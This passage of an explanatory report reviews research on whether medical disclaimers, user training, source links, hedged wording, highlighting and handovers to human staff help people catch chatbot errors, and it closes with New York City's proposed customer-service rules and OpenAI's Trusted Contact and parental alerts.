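In half of the 128 conversations, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of those 64 conversations, compared with 4 of the 64 without the message. They still said they would follow the harmful advice in 42% of all conversations.

The effect is large, but it reflects what people said they would do in an imagined situation. All the advice was harmful, so the experiment also can't show how many people would see a doctor unnecessarily because of the message.

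In interviews, some participants thought a disclaimer made the assistant more credible, because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others thought it stated the obvious or existed to protect the company, and several expected to ignore it if they heard it every time.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) looked at accuracy, tone and disclaimers together. They asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, participants disagreed with 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.3, much higher than in the HealthTap experiment. Some of the bad advice was easy to spot, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. Only 42% disagreed when the chatbot attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration.

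The disclaimers had no consistent relationship with people's willingness to seek a second opinion. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. The highest figure was for the bad advice about heartburn, which most people had recognized as wrong, so the advice may have worried them more than the disclaimer did.

The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because Denecke and Gabarron didn't test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without one. The disclaimers also differed in wording, and all participants saw the answers in the same order. The researchers judged which answers were accurate without asking a clinician.

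### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

Newer chatbots include medical disclaimers less often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

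The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate varied widely by subject. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Even then, a person asking about warfarin and ibuprofen would almost never have seen a disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. The second figure looks like a mistake. Their results for the four models from 2025 average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers with 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The share did fall, but by less than they report.

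The definition of a disclaimer matters even more, because the researchers didn't count "I suggest you consult your physician" as one, and models still give that advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. By their count, 97% of the 908 answers recommended seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The models recommended urgent care more often in serious cases, which makes their advice more informative than a fixed notice. But three of the four usually also told people with minor complaints to see a doctor, and users who hear this every time may stop taking it seriously.

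More recent tests show that some chatbots still include explicit disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a health disclaimer. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included one in every text answer. When the questions involved images, the overall share fell to 28%, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave none.

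The rate of disclaimers can vary greatly even for one model. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of children with cerebral palsy, found that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 11.7% for versions of GPT-4o on mammograms. Disclaimers became much rarer in one large set of tests, but how often a user sees one still depends on the question, the model and whether there is an image.

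### Is a general notice worth having?

Critics of general notices point out that they don't tell users which answers are wrong. Disclaimers that appear only some of the time can have the same problem. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about different eye emergencies had a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A user who relied on the disclaimers to judge which answers were safe would have been misled.

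Critics also suspect that notices mainly benefit providers. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that disclaimer use varied by chatbot and date, apparently because companies had changed their systems. It concludes that disclaimers may protect companies from liability but are unlikely to improve health when used so inconsistently. Blanchard and colleagues think the legal protection is also limited.

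Removing disclaimers can also serve a provider's interests. In the *MIT Technology Review* article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the HealthTap experiment, says that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use chatbots more. He also objects to companies leaving users to judge the answers, which he says can "basically free" them of "the obligation to provide the correct advice".

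The best argument for a notice is that it costs almost nothing. Suppose 5% of answers contain a subtle error and a warning raises the share that users recognize from 25% to 32%, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Users would then notice about one more error in every 300 answers. Each person would benefit very little, but across billions of messages users would notice a great many more errors. Sharma and colleagues go further and call for disclaimers in every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the case is.

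This estimate is probably too high for everyday use. The participants were rating accuracy and had seen the warning for only about 16 minutes, while a regular user may see the same notice every day for years. People learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant, which is called *alarm fatigue*. Bo and colleagues suspect that fixed reminders work best for new or occasional users, and suggest showing reminders only when errors are more likely. Bickmore and colleagues likewise recommend saving warnings for medical questions where the user might act on the answer.

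Providers have little reason to remove a general notice, since the trials found no clear harm from it. But the notice is a very weak safeguard and is no substitute for checking answers or making them more accurate.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Training can give users information that a general notice lacks. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, an Australian trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The analysis included 592 adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants rated how likely they were to ask it about higher-risk and lower-risk health situations.

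For the higher-risk situations, the average was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 for people who had seen neither. The materials made no difference for the lower-risk situations, so people had learned to distinguish between types of question rather than simply becoming wary of ChatGPT.

Ayre and colleagues measured participants' intentions and did not give them answers to judge. Someone who decides not to ask a risky question avoids a possible error but may also miss a correct answer. Whether this makes them safer depends on whether they then ask a better source or just guess.

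Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people more specific information. Their 225 participants identified birds, satellite images or fake reviews, some with help from an AI. The researchers told those who had help that the AI was 90% accurate overall. Ten of the 30 items were of kinds the AI often got wrong, and for these, one group also saw its much lower accuracy on that kind of item.

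These descriptions could improve people's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the difficult items and relied on it more for the others, where it was usually right. A general warning can't be expected to increase that reliance.

The descriptions made little difference when people could already see the AI's mistakes, or when they knew it was wrong but couldn't find the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues made the task easier than it would be with a chatbot by showing the description exactly when it applied. Someone who has taken a course on a chatbot's weaknesses has to remember them and recognize when one applies.

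An earlier study taught people where a language model tends to fail, but this didn't help them answer more questions correctly when using the model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was the wrong measure, since someone may know that a model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They instead asked 20 people which of 20 questions they would use the model for, before and after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses.

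Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting where the model would fail, but the results varied by subject. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. Half-remembered lessons can therefore make people worse at judging when to use a chatbot.

The study was small and had no comparison group, and participants answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, not typical users. Stringham and colleagues had first tried recruiting people online, but some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task.

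As models improve, there may also be fewer weak topics to teach users about. Stringham and colleagues looked for topics in school mathematics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If a model's remaining errors are spread over many topics, a short list of weaknesses won't cover most of them, and the list may be out of date after the next update.

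Some weaknesses may last longer. In the July 2026 test on Australian clinical policy, most of the wrong answers models gave without a policy text stated outdated rules. The warning "Check the date of any official rule" is short enough to remember and would have helped the woman with the passport. It is unclear whether it would lead users to check the answers that need checking, since Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examine answers on different subjects.

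Even a well-trained user may need someone to ask. The man on warfarin could learn that chatbots make mistakes about drug interactions and correctly decide not to trust the answer, but he would still not know what to take for his sore knee.

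## Can answers be presented so that errors are easier to see?

Warnings and training try to change the user. A developer can also change the answer, so that a mistake is easier to notice or check. Suppose someone asks whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The true share is about half, but the chatbot says yes. Here is the same mistake in three forms:

| Form | Answer | What a lay reader could detect |
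|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Yes, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil." | Nothing, unless she already has a rough idea of the populations |
| With an explanation | "Yes, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It has about 213 million people, and the continent has about 430 million." | A contradiction, if she does the division: 213 million is about half of 430 million |
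| With a source and marked uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Source: a table of populations by country." | That the answer is worth checking, and where to check it; she finds the mistake only if she opens the table |

The explanation exposes the mistake only by luck. If the chatbot had also put Brazil's population at 300 million, the arithmetic would have worked out and the explanation would have made the wrong answer more convincing. The third form helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, and if the page it cites contains the facts that settle the question.

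### Explanations, source links and contradictions

The Brazil question comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports two studies. In the first, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Of ChatGPT's 48 first answers, 34 were right and 13 were wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones.

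Participants then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, all from wrong to right, and in two of those cases ChatGPT had switched to the right answer first. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after reading a source. Contradictions also made people suspicious, as when ChatGPT's output included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often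 than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice.

The second study tested these features separately. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

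| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with plain wrong answers more often than with plain right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. Participants had a follow-up question about 65% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 28% of those with one. Source links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

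Participants scored highest when Theta gave links and no explanations (about 53%, compared with 52% with both), but only because Theta was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored 69% with links alone and 74% with both. Links alone lead to higher scores only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time, so the result doesn't show that chatbots should leave out explanations.

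Chatbots already explain most of their answers, so the practical question is whether to add links to an explanation. In this experiment, adding links led people to reject about six more wrong answers in every hundred, without making them reject more right ones.

Most participants never opened a link. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened at least one source, 24.2% when they left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted 63% of wrong answers after opening a source, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A reader who opens a long page still has to find the relevant line and notice that it conflicts with the answer.

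Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Participants still agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and there were only three, so some of the difference may come from the questions. People caught far more contradictions in the earlier experiment on flawed reasoning, where the researchers asked them whether there was an error.

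Software could look for contradictions and highlight them, as Kim and colleagues suggest. This would help with the Brazil answer but not with the passport answer, which was wrong but consistent.

### Statements of uncertainty

The main trials of hedged wording date from before 2025 and used older systems, so they are better evidence of how people react to expressed doubt than of what current chatbots do.

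*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. Only 4% relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But people clearly notice such wording, and a developer who swaps one phrase for a near synonym may change how much people rely on the answer.

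*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt. The study's 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

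People who saw AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw answers with no doubt. Those who saw doubt expressed impersonally got 68%, which was not significantly better than the group who saw none. People with no AI did best, at 74%. In that group, 93% said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw confident AI answers.

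The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no sign of an error. This makes it possible to estimate what a hedge does to a right answer and to a wrong one:

| Wording | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
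| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge therefore saved people from 8.4 wrong answers in every hundred and cost them 3.0 right ones. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, and *q* is the chance that a hedged answer is wrong. The hedge then does more good than harm when

8.4 × *q* > 3.0 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. The differences behind these thresholds are uncertain, so they are only rough guides. But a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and hedges at random would hedge 19 right answers for every wrong one, far too many for the hedges to pay off.

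If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it could easily be for the man on warfarin, the threshold for the first-person hedge falls to about 3%. Even hedging every answer would then be worthwhile if 5% were wrong, at least until people learned to ignore the hedge.

### When the signal has to track errors

Developers often aim for calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the answers labeled 80% certain are right. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time could meet this standard by adding "I am 95% sure" to every answer. To help users find errors, its stated confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

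Models do have some information of this kind. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's internal confidence had a d′ of about 0.95 on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a chatbot with an equally good signal is wrong 5% of the time, and its developer wants at least 26% of its hedged answers to be wrong. By the same signal detection theory as before, it could hedge about 2% of its right answers and only 14% of its wrong ones, leaving 86% of its errors sounding confident.

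A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer, as gpt-5-thinking-mini often did in the SimpleQA test. Declining protects people from wrong answers more reliably than a hedge, which they can ignore, but it also withholds answers that would have been right.

Experiments on highlighting show that its effect depends heavily on the quality of the signal. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an older study using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length. For one SUV, the AI tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. In the comparison involving that SUV, 47% of people using the AI chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine.

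In a second experiment, with 120 people, the display showed measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 53% of people who saw the red figures chose the right car, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. When the display also showed more probable figures in green, the result was about the same, at 58%. The highlighting helped mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with two of 19 without it.

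This was close to an ideal case. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the task so that the first answer on the difficult pair was likely to be wrong and marked as doubtful. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every later query, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake with more confidence.

Highlighting worked less well when Bo and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's advice on the law school logic questions. They marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. When people had first chosen a different answer and the advice was wrong, they resisted it 62% of the time, compared with 44% without highlighting. But they also followed right advice less often (52% compared with 66%, though this drop could be due to chance). Their d′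 rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4, so most of the change came from people trusting all the advice less.

These two results are compatible because a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the sentence is true. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big", either of which would be fine, yet assign a high probability to the words of an outdated passport rule. In the SUV task, the highlighting applied only to measurements, where an improbable figure is more likely to be wrong.

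Design advice already draws on some of this research. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives examples of first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them with their own users. A figure such as 60% could be particularly misleading if nobody has checked how often the model is right when it gives that number.

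### When the source has to support the claim

A citation can fail in at least three ways. The source may not exist, it may exist but not support the sentence, or it may support the sentence and be wrong. A reader can often discover a fabricated source by clicking the link and finding that it's dead. She has to read a real page to find out that it doesn't support the claim. If an old travel blog repeats the outdated passport rule, reading it carefully will make her more confident in the mistake.

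Early AI search tools often failed in the second way. According to figures quoted in *LLMs might not be the future of search*, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences these tools generated, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are outdated because they describe the first generation of such products.

Newer models can still fabricate references, as ChatGPT-5.2 did with up to half of its references on rosacea. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether citations have improved. The rosacea result also can't be generalized to all current chatbots, especially those that search the web before answering.

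Bad citations may be worse than no citations, because people draw conclusions from links they never open. Some of Theta's users wrote that an answer with links seemed more credible. Users' confidence in their final answers also rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when a plain wrong answer came with links, even though fewer of them agreed with it. In the medical experiment, one participant wrote that they assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer. The good results for links in the 2025 experiment therefore depend on good sources. A chatbot with fabricated or irrelevant links would probably seem just as credible but give its users no way to find the mistake.

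A developer could make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim by showing the exact passage next to the claim, so that the reader compares two sentences instead of searching a page. For the passport question, a dated quotation from the embassy would show that the passport needs six months' validity. This helps only if the chatbot has found the right page, but then the user needs no special knowledge to see a conflict between the quotation and the answer.

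### Questions and steps that make users think

A chatbot can make its users do some of the reasoning instead of marking doubtful answers. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them the reasons. The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. Heikkilä explains in *A chatbot that asks questions* that people may think more critically about a chatbot's statements if they have to engage with them actively.

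For the Brazil answer, such a question might be "Is 213 million more than two thirds of 430 million?" Anyone with a calculator can then find the mistake. Errors about facts the reader doesn't know are harder to expose this way. A useful question for the woman with the passport would be "Does this country require a passport to be valid for longer than your stay?", but a chatbot that produced this question would probably have looked up the rule itself. Danry and colleagues tested judgments of logic, which people can often make from the statement alone.

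Other designs delay the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, another older study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. In five of the six versions of the task, a simulated AI, not a chatbot, suggested replacements. Three versions made people think first:

- they chose a replacement themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds
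- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

With these versions taken together, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

Choosing first helps most when the user already knows something about the subject. The woman with the passport might well have guessed that it only had to be valid until she flew home, and the chatbot's wrong answer would then have seemed to confirm her guess. Even people who disagree with a chatbot at first often adopt its answer. On the logic questions in the study by Bo and colleagues, people who got wrong advice and no other help switched to it in 56% of the cases where they had first chosen a different answer.

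Bo and colleagues also tried withholding the chatbot's conclusion. On the logic questions, the chatbot argued for an answer without naming it, and people resisted wrong advice 63% of the time instead of 44%. For the jars of chickpeas and jellybeans, it left out the last step of the calculation. People moved toward its estimate less often when it was worse than their own, but also when it was better (67% of the time, down from 91%). Some of them probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

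### Effort, annoyance and lost right answers

Most of these features take up more of users' time. Theta's users averaged 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had links but opened none. In the jar task, leaving out the last step of the calculation nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt.

People often dislike the designs that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most. These versions were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for users who rarely question an answer. In the medical experiment, first-person doubt lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Impersonal doubt didn't lower it, but also improved their answers less.

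Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a design is safe. In the first SUV experiment, people rated AI search at 4.41 out of 5 and ordinary search at 3.10, although more than half of the AI users had just chosen the wrong car on the difficult comparison. AI users also found their tool as reliable as search engine users found theirs. A company that chose its design by user ratings would have kept the AI unchanged. However, a safer design can have little effect on satisfaction. Highlighting the doubtful figures roughly doubled the share of correct choices without a statistically significant drop in ratings.

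These drawbacks are easier to justify if they affect only questions where a mistake could do serious harm. Software can't reliably detect wrong answers, but it can often identify a question about combining two drugs from its wording. A chatbot could answer a question about an old film immediately, but show the man on warfarin the relevant passage of the official leaflet above its own answer. Reading the passage would take him a few seconds, and he could see the warning about ibuprofen even if the chatbot's answer was wrong.

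## When does a chatbot hand over to a person, and does the handover work?

A user who sees a leaflet above an answer still has to judge the answer herself. A chatbot can also pass the conversation, or an alert about it, to a person, which is called *escalation*. This could be the best remedy for someone who can't assess an answer, because it gives her access to someone who knows the subject.

A handover only works if someone who can help is available. An airline has staff who know the entry rules and can open a booking. OpenAI has no equivalent staff, so ChatGPT has nobody to hand an ordinary question to. Handovers exist mainly in customer service, where companies already employ people to solve problems, and in crises, where a provider fears that a user may come to harm.

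### Five steps from the chatbot to a person

Imagine that the woman with the passport asks her airline's chatbot the same question and gets the same wrong answer. Five things have to happen before a member of staff can put her right:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something signals that she needs a person | She believes the answer, and the software notices nothing |
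| Threshold | The signal is strong enough for the system to act on | The company sets the bar high to save staff time |
| Queue | She waits until someone is free | She gives up, or the office is closed |
| Person | Someone with the facts and the authority takes over | The agent can't see the chat or can't change the booking |
| Report back | She learns the outcome | She hears nothing and assumes that all is well |

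A confident wrong answer can fail to set off any of the usual triggers for a handover. If the user has to ask for a person, she must first doubt the answer. Software that detects risk looks for signs such as talk of suicide, and her question contains none. Some systems hand over after repeated failures, but she got a clear reply on her first attempt.

Of the common triggers for a handover, only low confidence is meant to catch the chatbot's errors directly. With a signal as good as GPT-3.5's internal confidence, an airline that handed 10% of its chatbot's right answers to staff would also hand over about 37% of the wrong ones, and the other wrong answers would reach customers.

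Losses at the later steps add up quickly. Suppose customers question 30% of the wrong answers they get, and the system passes on 90% of those cases. Of these customers, 70% stay in the queue, 60% of those who stay reach someone able to fix the problem, and 90% of those hear the outcome. Multiplying the five figures gives about 10 corrected errors per 100 wrong answers. If every agent could fix the problem, the total would rise to 17, but the 70 errors that customers never questioned would remain.

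### What happens after a customer asks for help

In a good handover, the human agent can see the conversation, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the whole story. The agent also needs the authority to fix the problem. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a representative who takes a complaint but can't reverse the charge or reach anyone who can, which leaves the customer still stuck.

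There is little evidence on outcomes. According to Brinsa, New York City cites a 2023 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which chatbot users resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The survey predates today's chatbots, and it doesn't show that a person would have done better, since billing disputes are harder to settle than returns, whoever handles them.

Difficulty reaching a person was the most common customer service complaint in 2024 research by a trade group, according to CCW Digital's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches “Time is Money” Customer Service Improvement Initiative*. The same article reports that most customers are willing to try self-service even for complex problems, so many may object less to using a chatbot than to being unable to reach a person when it can't help.

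Companies often judge a chatbot by *containment*, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up counts as contained, just like one whose problem is solved. Here are two invented chatbots with 1,000 conversations each:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solved the problem | 700 | 500 |
| Customer gave up | 100 | 350 |
| Customer reached a person | 200 | 150 |
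| Containment | 80% | 85% |

Chatbot B has the better containment rate but solves 200 fewer problems. The measure also misses errors. If chatbot A told some of its 700 satisfied customers something false, the company would still count those conversations as successes, and the customers would believe they had been helped until they discovered the error at the airport.

### Can a company afford to let everyone ask?

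An obvious objection to guaranteeing an immediate handover is that companies don't have enough staff. Opus Research's *GenAI Cure for the Common CX Doom Loop* (2024) calls immediate access to a live agent on every call "a mathematic impossibility", because large companies have millions of customers and only thousands of agents.

That is true of immediate access on every call, but a short wait is a much easier target. Consider a company whose chatbot has 600 conversations an hour. One customer in ten asks for a person, and each of these customers needs ten minutes. That is enough work to keep ten agents busy all the time. The standard formula for call centers, which assumes that customers arrive at random and never hang up, gives these average waits:

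| Agents on duty | Average wait for a person |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grows without limit |
| 11 | 6.8 minutes |
| 12 | 2.2 minutes |
| 14 | 26 seconds |

Increasing the number of agents from 11 to 14 cuts the wait from nearly seven minutes to less than half a minute. But if an easier route led twice as many customers to ask for a person, the company would need at least 20 agents just to keep up. Some of those customers would already have correct answers but want to hear them from a person. The company can reduce this cost by improving the chatbot, but it is cheaper to make the route to a person hard to find, which is why regulators are interested.

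### New York City's proposal

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. The city's administration calls them the first of their kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rules would apply to any company doing business in the city when technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. They would cover old phone menus as well as chatbots (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*).

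A business would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person. If it gave them no way to reach one, the city would presume it was breaking the rules unless the business proved otherwise. According to Brinsa, the draft describes a single step for reaching a person, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait.

When no one is free, or the wait would be unreasonable, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives:

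- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

In *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, Gold (2026) summarizes the rule as requiring businesses to connect people to a human agent quickly when a chatbot can't help. The seven alternatives make the duty weaker, because a company could give a customer an email address instead of a conversation. Some people would still welcome an alternative to a conversation. One commenter on the proposal had spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's phone system to leave information the staff had asked for, and wanted only a voicemail inbox.

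Repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them irrelevant or wrong information, could also count as a deceptive and unconscionable practice. The penalty would be $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 after that, and the business would owe restitution to the people it harmed. This could help a customer who knows that the chatbot got her refund wrong, but the woman with the passport wouldn't press 0, because she thinks she already has her answer.

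The draft would have businesses count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count is a useful check on the first, since someone who returns within three days probably didn't get what she needed. But the second count would miss people who gave up for good or discovered a mistake weeks later.

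The required records would separate customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative, but Brinsa notes that they wouldn't show whether the person then corrected the charge or returned the call. A company could therefore complete every handover and still leave many problems unsolved.

Washington State's *WAC 480-120-133* imposes a similar duty on telephone companies, whose automated systems must offer callers a live representative, or transfer them to one, within the first 60 seconds of the recorded message. Federal officials also planned rules on ineffective customer service chatbots in 2024, according to Fisher Phillips' *White House Takes Aim at Inefficient Business Practices* (2024). Sundaram reports that few if any of the recent state chatbot laws focus on customer service.

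The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. When it proposed the rules, it had not set a date for them to take effect. Samuel Levine, the head of the department, said businesses would get a transition period.

### Trusted Contact

In a crisis, the reason for escalation is usually something the user has written, not a mistake by the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature for adults that lets ChatGPT alert a friend or relative when a user may be in danger of self-harm. It works as follows:

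1. The user names one adult as a trusted contact in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. The feature doesn't work until they do.
3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
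5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text message or notification in the app.

The alert includes the general reason, a request that the contact check in, and a link to advice on how to talk about it. It contains no details or transcript of the chat.

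The design tries to address some of the weak points of escalation. Users know that an alert may be sent, and a person reviews every alert first. The alert goes to someone who can phone or visit to ask how their friend is, which doesn't require clinical training.

But the feature protects only people who signed up before they needed it and whose contact accepted. It doesn't help someone with nobody to name, who may particularly need help. The later steps also take time. An hour is slow for a person in immediate danger, even if it is fast for a team reviewing sensitive conversations, and a contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning. For this reason, ChatGPT also directs users to crisis lines and emergency services, which don't depend on the review.

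The reviewers decide whether to alert the contact. OpenAI describes no role for them in the conversation, such as taking over from ChatGPT or correcting what it told the user. The feature also would not have helped the man on warfarin. He may be in danger, but he has no wish to hurt himself, and his question about a sore knee contains no sign of self-harm for the system to detect. Trusted Contact can bring a person into a few of the most serious conversations, but it does not check medical advice.

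### Alerts to parents

Parents can also link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI introduced this in September 2025 and added notifications about eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. As with Trusted Contact, reviewers decide whether to send an alert, and the parent doesn't see the conversation.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested the alerts in October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the group's researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They linked each to a parent account, waited at least a day, and then put the same 30 questions to every teen account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

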